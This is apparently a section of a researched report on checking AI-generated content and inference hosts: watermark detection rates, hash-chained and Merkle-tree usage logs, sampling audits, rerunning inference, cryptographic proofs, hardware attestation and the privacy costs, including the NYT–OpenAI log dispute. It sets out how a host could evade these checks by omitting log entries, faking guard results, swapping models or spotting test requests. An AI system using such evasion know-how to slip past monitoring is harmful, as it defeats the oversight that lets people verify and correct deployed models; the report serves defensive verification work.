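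In this example, a missing mark still lowers the chance that a text is AI-generated from 30% to 11%. The size of the drop depends on which models people use. If all 30,000 AI texts had come from altered open models, about 26% of the unflagged texts would be AI-generated, and the publisher would have learned almost nothing from a missing mark. A missing mark is weakest as evidence when people have a reason to hide their use of AI, because they are especially likely to choose an unmarked model or rewrite the text.

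A flag also becomes less reliable when AI text is rare. If only 1,000 of the 100,000 texts were AI-generated, all with intact marks, the detector would correctly flag 950 of them and wrongly flag 990 human-written texts, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

These calculations depend on the actual false-alarm rate. Xue and colleagues set their detector to a 1% false-alarm rate and measured 1.06% on new human writing and 1.28% on unmarked text from the same model. They also marked three models separately, and each model's detector flagged 91% to 92% of that model's texts and at most 1.3% of the other two models' texts. A good mark can therefore indicate which marked model a text came from, unless someone has forged the mark.

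A genuine mark does not identify the person who used the model or show that the content is false. If a charity used the model to translate an accurate report, the translation would carry the same mark as a fraudster's letter written with that model. If the fraudster had used a fine-tuned copy of the model, the letter might carry no detectable mark.

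## How an outside party could inspect logs and trust them

A watermark in a fraudster's letter shows at most which model wrote it. If the model ran on a host's servers and the host kept a log, an inspector could also find out which account requested the letter, how the request was worded, and whether a guard model flagged it. Because the host wrote the log, the inspector has to check that nobody has changed it since, that nothing is missing, and that the host ran the model and the guard model named in it.

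### What a log contains and who holds it

A usage log normally has one entry per request, and whoever keeps the log decides how much detail to record. An entry that allowed a thorough inspection might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Example | What an inspector could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Time and account | 14:02, customer 381 | Whether one customer repeatedly misuses the model |
| Model | Name, precision and hash of the weights | Whether the host served the model it advertised |
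| Prompt and response | Full text | Misuse, harmful mistakes, and whether a given text came from this system |
| Settings | Temperature and random seed | How to rerun the request |
| Guard result | Guard version, "unsafe", blocked | Whether the safety module was on and what happened next |
| Token counts | 212 in, 540 out | Whether the log agrees with bills and hardware use |

An inspector should check the guard results in a log, because a host that switched its guard off to save money could still write "safe" in every entry. If the guard is an open-weight model, the inspector can run the same version on a sample of the logged messages and compare the results.

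A host could also search its log to find out whether its system produced a particular text. This would help when fine-tuning has removed a model's watermark, but a newspaper checking a text's origin would still have to guess which host to ask. Weil's *Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a law firm's summary of a draft European code, lists logging and fingerprinting as options where metadata and watermarks are unreliable. A host that stored only a hash of each response could recognise an exact copy, but not one with a single comma changed. Hashing every run of ten words would also catch lightly edited copies, but would produce some false matches on common phrases.

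Whoever runs the model holds the log, whether that is the developer, a third-party host or a private user. A deployer or a routing company may keep a second record of the same exchange, which an inspector can compare with the host's. A private user can switch off logging as easily as they can switch off a filter.

### Making later changes visible

A tamper-evident log uses hashes, the same short codes that reveal changes to a signed image. Suppose a host has logged three requests: a letter, some malware and a recipe. It can link them in a hash chain:

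1. The host hashes entry 1 to get the fingerprint c₁.
2. It hashes entry 2 together with c₁ to get c₂.
3. It hashes entry 3 together with c₂ to get c₃.
4. It sends c₃ to the inspector, who keeps a copy.

If the host later replaces the malware request with something harmless, c₂ changes. Since c₃ depends on c₂, c₃ changes too and no longer matches the inspector's copy. Without that copy, the host could alter entry 2, recalculate the later fingerprints and present a chain that looks intact. Even with the copy, the host can rewrite, undetected, anything it has added since it last sent a fingerprint, so a host that sends one every hour can rewrite up to an hour of its log.

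Checking a single entry in a chain is inconvenient because the inspector has to rehash every entry that follows. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. With four entries, the host hashes each one to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. It then hashes h₁ with h₂ to get h₁₂, and h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄. Finally, it hashes h₁₂ with h₃₄ to get the root, a single fingerprint for the whole log, and gives it to the inspector.

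To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the host supplies entry 3, h₄ and h₁₂. The inspector hashes the entry to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂ and compares the result with the root. The inspector doesn't have to see any other entry. Each doubling of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 entries, so a log of a million needs about 20 fingerprints, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

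A private user could adopt the same method. The protein researcher in Sokhansanj's example could send a daily fingerprint of the log to a university office. The office would learn nothing about the work but could later confirm that nobody had edited the log since that day.

### Requests that never reached the log

Neither a chain nor a tree reveals a request that the host never recorded. If the host writes malware for a customer and leaves out the entry, the remaining entries still form a valid chain, and every proof from the tree still passes verification. The researcher could also run some sessions in a second program that keeps no log. This is the completeness problem, and inspectors have only partial remedies for it.

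A host could give each user a signed receipt containing a fingerprint of the exchange. If the log had no matching entry, the user could prove that the host had left it out. Receipts suit customers who want a record, such as a hospital that may have to show what advice its software gave, but a fraudster prefers to have no entry and won't report a missing one.

The inspector can also send test requests from ordinary-looking accounts and check that the log contains them. If a host omits 5% of all requests at random, 59 test requests give a 95% chance that at least one will be missing. But this method would probably not detect a host that omits only one favoured customer's requests.

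An outside party could also compare the log with the host's bills, electricity use or hardware capacity. A large gap would suggest unrecorded work, but a small one would be lost in normal variation. OpenRouter processes roughly 25 trillion tokens a day, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026). Ten thousand fraudulent emails of 300 tokens each would be about one eight-millionth of that.

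Verifying an international pause on AI training raises the same difficulty. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, writes that technical checks on declared work could include zero-knowledge proofs or rerunning samples, alongside measures to account for undeclared computation.

### How many entries to read

Nobody can read a million entries, but a random sample can be informative. If a fraction f of the entries break the rules and the inspector reads n entries chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

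1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

If 1 log entry in 1,000 breaks the rules, an inspector who reads 3,000 randomly chosen entries has a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. Reading 300 gives only a 26% chance. In general, a 95% chance requires reading about 3/f entries, where f is the fraction of entries that break the rules. The size of the log hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

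Sampling is therefore good at finding common failures, such as a guard that a host has switched off for a tenth of its traffic, but not rare ones. If one request in a million helps someone plan an attack, a sample of 3,000 has a 0.3% chance of including it. To look for rare cases, the inspector would have to run a classifier over the whole log and read what it flags. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the inspector would read about 10,000 harmless entries from a log of a million.

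The formula also holds only if the inspector recognises every violation. If the inspector misses three in ten, the sample has to grow from 3,000 to about 4,300 to give the same 95% chance.

The host must hand over the root of its hash tree before anyone chooses the sample, or it could alter the chosen entries first. The choice must also be unpredictable. *VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for checking models hosted on many independent computers, publishes the roots on a blockchain and uses a verifiable random function to choose what to check. Nobody can predict the function's output without the key, but anyone can verify it afterwards. The entries in *VeriLLM* are intermediate results of the model's calculations, though the same procedure would work for requests.

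### Rerunning samples

Even a complete and unaltered log could name the wrong model. A host can save money by serving a smaller or more heavily quantised model than it advertises. When Moonshot compared tool use by its Kimi K2 model across hosting companies, some hosts' versions were only 61–72% similar to its own reference version. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on FAR.AI's website, says that proving which model version is running is technically tractable and commercially useful, because an auditor could then determine whether earlier evaluations still apply.

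Open weights make logs easier to check, because the inspector can download the declared model and run the logged prompts again. However, the answers may differ even if the host is honest. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. In one experiment, researchers gave a Qwen model with 235 billion weights the same prompt 1,000 times, with random sampling turned off, and got 80 different answers.

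Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, measure whether a difference is small enough for rounding to explain. Many programs choose a token by adding random noise to each candidate's score:

z<sub>i</sub> = ℓ<sub>i</sub> + T · g<sub>i</sub>

Here ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice, and g<sub>i</sub> is noise generated from a random seed. The program picks the token with the highest z. An inspector who knows the seed can recreate the noise, calculate z for every candidate token and find the one the declared model should have chosen. The inspector then subtracts the z of the host's token from the z of the expected token.

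Suppose the inspector expects "grey", with a z of 8.42, and the host's answer has "overcast", with 8.41. Rounding could easily explain a difference of 0.01, but a difference of 3 would suggest that the host used a different model or different settings. One token is weak evidence, so the inspector averages the differences over many tokens and compares the average with results from trusted machines.

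More than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the host was honest. After 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a model quantised to four bits from the original almost perfectly. Smaller changes were harder to detect. For one Qwen model, Karvonen and colleagues had trouble detecting a temperature increase from 1.0 to 1.1, because honest results from two types of graphics card also differed.

The inspector can run a finished text through the model all at once, which is often three to five times as fast as generating it token by token. Checking 1% of a host's output might therefore take roughly 0.2–0.3% of the computing power the host used to generate all of it.

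The host must record the seed but should not be free to choose it, since it could otherwise try many seeds and keep the answer it liked best. The host and the inspector must also use random numbers in exactly the same way. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that some versions of Ollama skip the random draw when filters leave only one possible token. If the inspector's program still made that draw, the two programs would use different random numbers from then on.

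Inspectors don't need random seeds if they send their own requests with the temperature set to zero. Karvonen and colleagues did this in a small study of companies hosting Llama 3.1, and anyone could do the same for other public models today. But a host that recognised the test requests could send them to the full model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. Rerunning entries from a log avoids this, because the inspector chooses which entries to check after the host has answered them.

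Another method records features of the model's internal calculations along with the output. Ong's *TOPLOC* describes a version that stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens and made no errors in its developers' tests. Karvonen and colleagues found that it could not detect small changes such as quantisation. They also identify a more basic limit. The host could write any text, run the declared model over it and record valid features, so a valid record does not prove that the model wrote the text.

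To check a log by rerunning the model, an inspector needs the weights and the full prompts. A host that has fine-tuned an open model on its own data may refuse to share the new weights, and its customers may object to an inspector reading their prompts.

### Proofs of computation

A host can attach a mathematical proof to each response showing that the model's weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof later without the weights or a graphics card. If the proof is "zero-knowledge", it reveals nothing else about the weights.

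Checking a calculation can take much less computation than repeating it. Most of a language model's computation is multiplication of matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a host claims that A × B = C, where each table has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns. Repeating the calculation would take 125 billion multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random list of 5,000 numbers, r, and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes 75 million. If any number in C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ.

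Proof systems extend this idea to the whole model. The host commits to the weights and intermediate results by publishing their hashes, then shows that these values satisfy the model's equations at randomly chosen points. The random choices come from the hashes, so the host cannot pick convenient ones, and the checker doesn't have to be present.

Until recently such proofs were too slow for practical use. *zkLLM*, a system from 2024, could handle models with up to 13 billion weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model of that size would take about 18 days, plus 23 days of preparation.

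Two systems from November 2026 are far faster. A team from Anthropic and several universities and companies presented FlashProve in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system designed for auditing open-weight models. The figures for *zkLLM* come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

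| System | Model tested | Proving speed | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *zkLLM* | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds per run of the model | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion (about 17 billion active per token) | About 110 tokens a second on one graphics card | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 17 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics card | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds |

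The only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). At FlashProve's speed, proving 1,000 tokens takes about nine seconds.

Proving still takes much more computing than running the model. Pogorelec (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 72 to 94 times the normal computing in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own program for running the model, so the two ranges have different baselines. Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving a million such requests would cost $64,000, and proving a random 1% of them would cost $640.

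Sable's proofs leak some information about the weights, so they are not zero-knowledge, but the leak doesn't matter if the weights are already public. Public weights also make the model simple to identify, since anyone can download them and recalculate the fingerprint that the proof refers to.

Both systems prove responses from a modified version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding is too unpredictable to prove exactly. For Qwen2.5, Sable's version agreed with the normal model on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. For two newer Qwen models, Sable's versions scored within two points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. A host that wanted to prove its responses would have to serve the whole-number version to customers.

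An inspector also needs to know exactly what a proof covers. Solberg writes that a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, and that a response cut short would pass as a complete one. A Sable proof covers every token, the random choices and the point where the text stops. Solberg is promoting a rival system, but anyone can check these design differences in the published code.

The guarantee depends on the software as well as the mathematics. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to verify the protocol. According to Pogorelec, they don't promise that their paper, the Lean version and the program people run all match. They advise people to check the Lean statements by hand.

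Other researchers save time by proving less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* has the host commit to all its intermediate results but reveal only a few, so the checker sees only a small part of the calculation. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with *zkLLM*. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer so that many machines can work on it at once, though so far only for small models.

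*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lets the host run its normal software and proves random samples of the calculation afterwards. The chance of catching a cheat follows the same formula as for reading a log. If half of the calculation is wrong, five random checks catch it 97% of the time. Song requires 105 checks in each of three groups, because a dishonest host could make many secret attempts and publish only a lucky one. With 105 checks, the host's chance of cheating successfully stays below one in a trillion even after 2<sup>64</sup> attempts.

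With these settings, a host could still pass while skipping just under half of the calculation every time. Lowering the threshold to a tenth requires 691 checks in each group and about 6.6 times as much proving work. The prototype took 450 seconds on a graphics card to produce a proof involving a model with only 0.6 billion weights, so its speed for large models remains uncertain.

A proof for the main model also doesn't show whether a guard checked the response. The host would need another proof for the guard, and neither proof would show that the log was complete. For an open model, rerunning samples usually takes much less compute. Proofs make more sense when the host won't share its fine-tuned weights, or when many people want to check the same response.

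### Attestation from protected hardware

Attestation can cover the whole program that handles a request, including the guard and the logging function. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. The process has four steps:

1. The processor computes a hash of the software as it loads.
2. It signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
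3. The inspector checks the signature using the manufacturer's public key.
4. The inspector compares the hash with one computed from published source code.

If the approved program records every request before it releases the response, the host can't omit an entry without running different software, which would have a different hash. This solves much of the completeness problem on that machine, but the host could still run another copy of the model on an ordinary server, which is easy with an open-weight model.

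*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for safety testing, which ran Llama 3.1 8B, quantised to four bits, on Amazon's protected hardware. The auditor's test runs on the developer's model inside the protected area, so neither side sees the other's files. The hardware then signs a record that links the model, the test and the score. When someone later uses the model, another signed record links the prompt and response to that score, and the user could show it to a regulator.

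The prototype was slow and expensive, mainly because Amazon's protected area ran on ordinary processors rather than graphics cards. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same model cost $2.61 on similar processors without protection, and an unquantised version cost $0.12 on a graphics card. The protected version produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the graphics card. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to be as low as fivefold on graphics cards that support protection. When they wrote, such cards could not yet combine their protected areas, which limited the size of the model.

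With attestation, an inspector trusts the chip manufacturer instead of the host. Song says this means trusting the manufacturer's keys, its built-in software and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that people can choose which result to believe. But each added system is another place where secrets could leak, and an attacker would need to break only one to expose the model.

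### What outsiders have inspected so far

There appears to be no published account of an outside party inspecting the usage logs of an open-weight model. OpenRouter's study of its own traffic was research, not an outside inspection. The nearest examples are volunteer reviews of the software that some hosts run on protected hardware.

Phala, NEAR AI and Venice are smaller companies that offer open models this way. According to Miller, the hosts publish source code and its fingerprints, the hardware signs a certificate for the software that is running, and public records preserve these certificates. A reviewer can therefore work out what a host was running on a given day, even months later. OpenAI said in November that it was testing a similar service.

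These reviews have found real problems but missed others. A company called teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, has reviewed every version of NEAR AI's software since July, dozens in all. In August it noted that some control functions had no password. In November attackers got in through those functions, also using two weaknesses that the reviews had missed. Four volunteer reviews of Venice's encryption, including one by Miller, overlooked a flaw that another researcher later found in the same code.

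In another November breach, at Phala, the server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Miller concludes that protected hardware "only helps if it's used". The NEAR AI case shows that attestation, which identifies the code that is running, doesn't establish that the code is safe. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this software, done in 2025 on a component that several of these hosts share.

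These hosts use attestation to support a promise that they keep no prompts, so an inspector would find no usage records to read. The same hardware could instead prove that a host logs every request, depending on the host's published code.

Outsiders can still test some of a host's promises without seeing its logs. The security researcher HD Moore sent AI providers prompts containing fake secrets and watched for anyone trying to use the secrets. Some people did, which pointed to a breach or misuse, and OpenRouter disconnected three hosts. This method can expose a leak of customers' prompts, but it can't show whether a host acts against customers who ask for malware.

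### Locked and encrypted models

All these methods depend on a host that agrees to inspection. A developer could make agreement a condition of using the model by distributing only encrypted weights. Schnabl and colleagues already do this to protect a developer's model during an audit, and the same steps could enforce logging:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the host.
2. The host starts an approved program, including the logger, in protected hardware.
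3. The hardware creates a new pair of keys and sends the developer the public one with a signed hash of the program.
4. The developer checks the hash, encrypts the key to the weights with that public key and sends it back.
5. The protected program decrypts the model, which never leaves the protected area in readable form.

If a host removed the logger, the program's hash would change and the host would not receive the key. The developer could also require a new key every month and refuse it to a host that had not let an inspector see its log. In principle, this could also work on a private computer with suitable hardware.

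A model distributed this way is no longer open-weight. Users could not examine its weights, merge it or fine-tune it freely. Schnabl and colleagues include a protected program that quantises a model and certifies the result, so users could make some changes, but only those the developer has approved in advance. A law firm could not count on long-term access to the model, because the developer could stop issuing keys. The developer would regain much of the control that open release gives up, including the power to recall the model, but would lose that control if someone broke into one protected machine and copied the decrypted weights.

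Gomes suggests having chips limit the computing power available to software that provides no attestation, which would put pressure on users without requiring encrypted weights. Anyone could still download and study the model, but large-scale use would require approved software. As with his other proposed chip rules, the limit would not apply to small jobs or existing chips.

Locking also works only for models that developers choose to lock. People who object to inspection can use an unlocked open-weight model instead, and the best of these are only a few months behind the best closed models.

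## What marking and log inspection reveal about users

Many people run models locally so that nobody else can see their prompts. A local model can keep medical records, legal files and an engineer's unpatented designs off a provider's servers. Researchers have also built offline chatbots that help people manage high blood pressure. *AI Goes Off the Grid* adds political reasons. An activist may prefer to draft leaflets on her own machine because a central service can record every prompt and its filters sometimes block legitimate requests about political organising.

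Any mark or log that an outsider can read reduces users' privacy. The size of the loss depends on what the mark or log contains and who can obtain it.

### Monitoring private computers

Sokhansanj considers monitoring personal computers impractical and a violation of rights. The authorities would have to scan everyone's computer to find a few harmful users. Suppose 10 million people run local models and 1,000 of them do something seriously harmful. A scanner that caught 90% of the harmful users and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 900 harmful users and about 100,000 innocent people. Harmful users could also disable the scanner, since they control their own machines.

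A victim of hidden misuse could answer that this privacy also protects the person who harmed them. *AI Goes Off the Grid* describes criminals who clone a relative's voice to get money over the phone, and acknowledges that local AI makes such crimes harder to investigate and prosecute. Someone who lost their savings this way can't ask a provider which account made the recording, because no provider was involved. Privacy at home is not absolute, since police can search a house with a warrant.

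A warrant can cover a computer too, but investigators need a suspect first. They can often find one through other evidence, such as the bank account that received the money. The victim's argument for compulsory logs is strongest when there is no such evidence, as with an anonymous deepfake meant only to humiliate someone. But compulsory logs could also put people in danger. A woman planning to leave an abusive partner might ask a local model for advice because he checks her online accounts, and a log on a shared laptop would show him her plans.

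### How much a mark can identify

A mark can record much more than the fact that AI made something, although it contains no prompts and so seems less intrusive than a log. A hidden message of 33 binary digits has about 8.6 billion possible values, enough to give everyone on Earth a different number. A 48-digit message would leave 15 digits for the date, enough to number every day for almost 90 years.

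If an activist's leaflet carries a mark that means only "made by AI", a hostile official learns that she used AI. If the mark includes an account number, the official can ask the provider for her name.

Even a timestamp can identify someone when combined with a log. A host that handles a million requests a day receives about 12 a second, so if a picture's metadata gives the exact second of its creation, an investigator with the host's log has only about a dozen requests to check. A model run locally leaves no host's log, but police who had seized several laptops could compare the timestamp with the files on each one.

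Watermarks in the weights of an open model are safer for users' privacy because everyone who downloads the same file gets the same watermark, which identifies the model rather than the user. To identify users, the developer would have to give each of them a different file, and the records would soon become unreliable as people shared copies.

Marks that identify people would expose law-abiding users more reliably than criminals. A fraudster can destroy a mark through fine-tuning or rewriting, or choose a model without one. An ordinary user who doesn't know about the mark will probably leave it in place. An identifying mark could still help a victim of voice-cloning fraud if it led police to the caller's device.

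WITNESS, a human-rights organisation that helps people film abuses, has long warned that governments could use provenance systems for surveillance. It wants marks to record how content was made, but not who made it. C2PA, which sets the main standard for signed metadata, has responded by making the creator's identity optional. Its standard also lets a later editor remove some sensitive statements from a file's history. These options protect people only if they are free to use them, and a platform or government could still refuse to accept pictures from unnamed authors.

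The European *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, also aims to keep personal details out of the metadata. It encourages companies to record the name of the AI system and its provider, but not privacy-sensitive information. If a user asks to add personal details, the code recommends putting them in a separate field. However, companies that sign the code must time-stamp the metadata wherever the system has access to the time, so anyone who can obtain a host's log may still be able to find the user.

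### Signing keys and detectors

Signed metadata creates another privacy problem on private machines. If each user has their own signing key, the same public key verifies everything they sign. Suppose the activist signs an anonymous leaflet and later uses the same program to make a birthday card for her sister. Anyone who sees both can tell that the same key signed them, and the card may reveal whose key it is.

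Using a new key for every file would break this link, but a trusted party would have to certify each key and could record who requested it. Group signatures prove that a member of a group signed a file without revealing which member. In many of these schemes, a manager can still identify the signer, so users would have to trust the manager.

The European code normally requires companies to protect their signing keys, but it makes an exception where this isn't possible. Its example is local deployment, where the key may not stay secret on a private machine. A signature made with such a key is weak evidence of who made the content.

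Checking for a mark can expose people as well. A journalist who uploads a leaked memo to an AI company's detector gives the company a copy of the memo and perhaps her network address. The code requires companies to delete uploaded content immediately after the check and use it for little besides the check, though they may keep basic traffic records for a limited time to prevent abuse. It encourages them to accept a derivative of the file that nobody could use to work out the file's meaning. Companies may also release the detector as software, so the memo never leaves the journalist's computer.

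These protections are hardest to provide for plain text, because publishing a text watermark's key would help forgers. The code also lets companies restrict text detectors to verified experts because their results are less reliable, so the journalist might have to identify herself before checking the memo.

### The dispute over ChatGPT conversations

The best-documented case of outsiders gaining access to a provider's logs involves a closed model. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles, and other publishers joined the litigation. They wanted logs of ChatGPT conversations to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their work.

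On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objects in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the logs included conversations users had chosen to delete, even though those conversations had nothing to do with the case. Until OpenAI got users' control over deletion restored, users could not rely on a deleted conversation being gone.

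According to OpenAI, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers later sought 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then proposed to search this sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang instead ordered the company to produce all 20 million, with identifying details removed.

In its November objection, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that, by the publishers' own account, at most 1,200 of the 20 million conversations (0.006%) could support their claim about copied articles. In December, OpenAI (2025) argued that disclosure on this scale broke the rule that demands for evidence must be proportionate. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026 and rejected the privacy objection, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright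 litigation*.

The first version of the ChatGPT logs that OpenAI produced was nearly useless because an AI tool had made 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation. Judge Wang called this "frankly mindboggling" and told OpenAI to redo it with fewer redactions (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*). OpenAI supplied a less redacted version a week later.

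Deciding how much to redact is hard. A conversation without a name can still identify the user if it mentions that she is the only vet in a particular village. Removing the village protects her, but it might also remove the words that match a newspaper article. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that a strict confidentiality order covers the logs, but that it is unclear how well the de-identification works.

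*New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before the company introduced a filter against reproducing protected text. In a July motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations, some of them after Wang's preservation order. They also say that it replaced more than a million conversations in the 20 million sample because it had deleted the originals. By their account, OpenAI said for two years that it could not readily search its logs, while holding 78 million de-identified conversations that it had already searched.

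*OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson called the accusation of concealing evidence false and described the publishers' demands as an attempt to get at users' unrelated conversations. No ruling on the sanctions appears to be public.

OpenAI's plan to run the search itself would have exposed far fewer users, but the publishers would have had to trust their opponent to search properly. A neutral expert appointed by the court could have searched the full logs and passed on only the matches. This would still have given one outsider access to private conversations, but far fewer people would have seen them.

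According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI says that its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations and that the publishers' experts found similarly low rates. The publishers argue that the deletions and replacements skewed the sample. Anderson Kill notes that the sample also left out temporary chats, deleted chats and business accounts. If the true rate were 24 in 20 million, an inspector would need a random sample of about 2.5 million conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one reproduction. Nearly all of those conversations would be unrelated to the case.

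On 6 November, Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside parties in the case. He had not yet decided whether training on the publishers' work was fair use when Hendrix (2026) described the litigation in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. Few people could afford to obtain a provider's logs through a lawsuit. By July, the Times had spent over $28 million on court fights with AI companies, according to O'Brien and Noveck (2026) in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*.

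A company that hosts open-weight models could face similar demands for its customers' conversations. Someone who runs a model locally leaves no log with a provider, but a court can still order them to hand over their own records. If Sokhansanj's protein researcher keeps a log to show that her work is responsible, an opponent in a lawsuit might demand to see it.

### Collecting less and recording more

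European data-protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. An inspector looking for misuse would prefer complete prompts, linked to accounts and kept for years. The two aims conflict because any data a host keeps for an inspector can also leak or end up in a lawsuit.

OpenAI keeps recent logs in searchable tables for 30 days before it deletes or compresses them, according to the News Plaintiffs. If a victim discovered a fraud three months after it happened, those tables would no longer help. A host could compromise by keeping the text for 30 days but the account number and guard results for a year. Once the text was deleted, an inspector could still see that a guard model had flagged an account 40 times, but could not check whether the flags were correct.

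The European code strongly favours keeping data to a minimum. It lets companies log their systems' outputs, but nothing else, so that they can recognise them later. Users must have control over what a company logs and how long it keeps it, and the company must delete the outputs once they have served their purpose. The code creates no general commitment to log or monitor prompts. Such a log could help a newspaper trace an article, but it is much less useful for catching misuse, because it leaves out what the user asked for and the user has some control over what is kept.

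### Reporting patterns of use

A host can give inspectors a summary of how people use its models without showing them any conversations. Anthropic's tool for this, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio*, uses AI models to read the conversations so that human reviewers don't have to. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how such summaries can reveal private information, sets out the main steps:

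1. A language model extracts the main features of each conversation, such as what the user wanted.
2. Software groups similar conversations into clusters.
3. It removes clusters with few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50.
4. A language model writes a summary of each remaining cluster.
5. Another model rates each summary's privacy from 1 to 5, with low scores for summaries that contain names or other identifying details.

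Tamkin and colleagues used Clio on a million Claude conversations, which ranged from advice on hairstyles to help with the programming tool Git. They report that Clio was accurate and protected privacy well in extensive tests. Anthropic has also used it to find coordinated abuse and watch for unexpected problems after launching new features.

Clio is better at finding campaigns than individuals. If 200 accounts ask for similar spam, their conversations can form a cluster that an inspector would notice. If one person asks how to poison a relative, step 3 will probably remove the conversation from the results. Finding that conversation would still take a classifier and a human reader.

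The minimum cluster size doesn't guarantee privacy either. If 49 of the 50 conversations in a cluster were fakes written by someone trying to learn about the other user, the summary might still describe that user. *CanaryBench* (2026) stress-tests cluster summaries for leaks. Its name refers to canaries, unique made-up details that testers plant in data to see whether they appear in the output. Such a test can prove that a system leaks, but it can't rule out leaks of the kinds of detail that the testers didn't plant.

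According to *Urania* (2025), a more basic weakness in Clio is that its protection depends on how well language models follow instructions to leave out private details. *Urania* therefore looks for a way to summarise conversations with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much a report can reveal about whether any one person's data were used. Let D be a set of users' data, and let D′ be the same set with one person removed. A reporting method M satisfies the definition if, for every set of possible reports S,

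Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 10% chance that a worker's conversations are in a data set about depression. If ε is 1, no report can raise that estimate above about 23%. If ε is 0.1, the limit is about 11%.

A host can make a simple count differentially private by adding random noise. If each user can change the count by at most one, the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 when ε is 0.1. That much noise hardly affects a count of 5,000 users who asked about depression, but it would hide three users who asked for help with a poison. A more precise report would reveal too much about each of those three people, so an inspector can't reliably detect very rare misuse under strong differential privacy.

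The protection also weakens with repeated reports. If a host published 12 monthly reports about the same users, each with an ε of 1, simple addition would give a total guarantee of ε = 12. The corresponding factor, e<sup>12</sup>, is about 163,000, which guarantees almost no protection.

Summaries are harder to protect than counts, because there is no simple way to add a little noise to a sentence. Tamkin and colleagues wrote that Clio's rich written descriptions made formal privacy guarantees difficult to apply. *Urania* examines whether summaries can meet the formal standard and still be useful, and builds a simplified version of Clio without the guarantee for comparison.

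### Protected hardware and local models

With either kind of summary, the host still holds the original conversations. To reduce this exposure, users' devices could encrypt conversations so that only an approved analysis program in protected hardware could read them. The hardware would attest to which program was running, and only the finished summary would leave it. But the hardware would release a summary even if the program had written a patient's name into it, so the program would still need something like differential privacy.

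Clio and the usual form of differential privacy need an operator who receives many people's data. Hosts receive this data, but nobody does when people run models on their own laptops. Protected hardware could analyse local use only if the program on each laptop sent it conversations, and many people run models locally to avoid sending their conversations anywhere.

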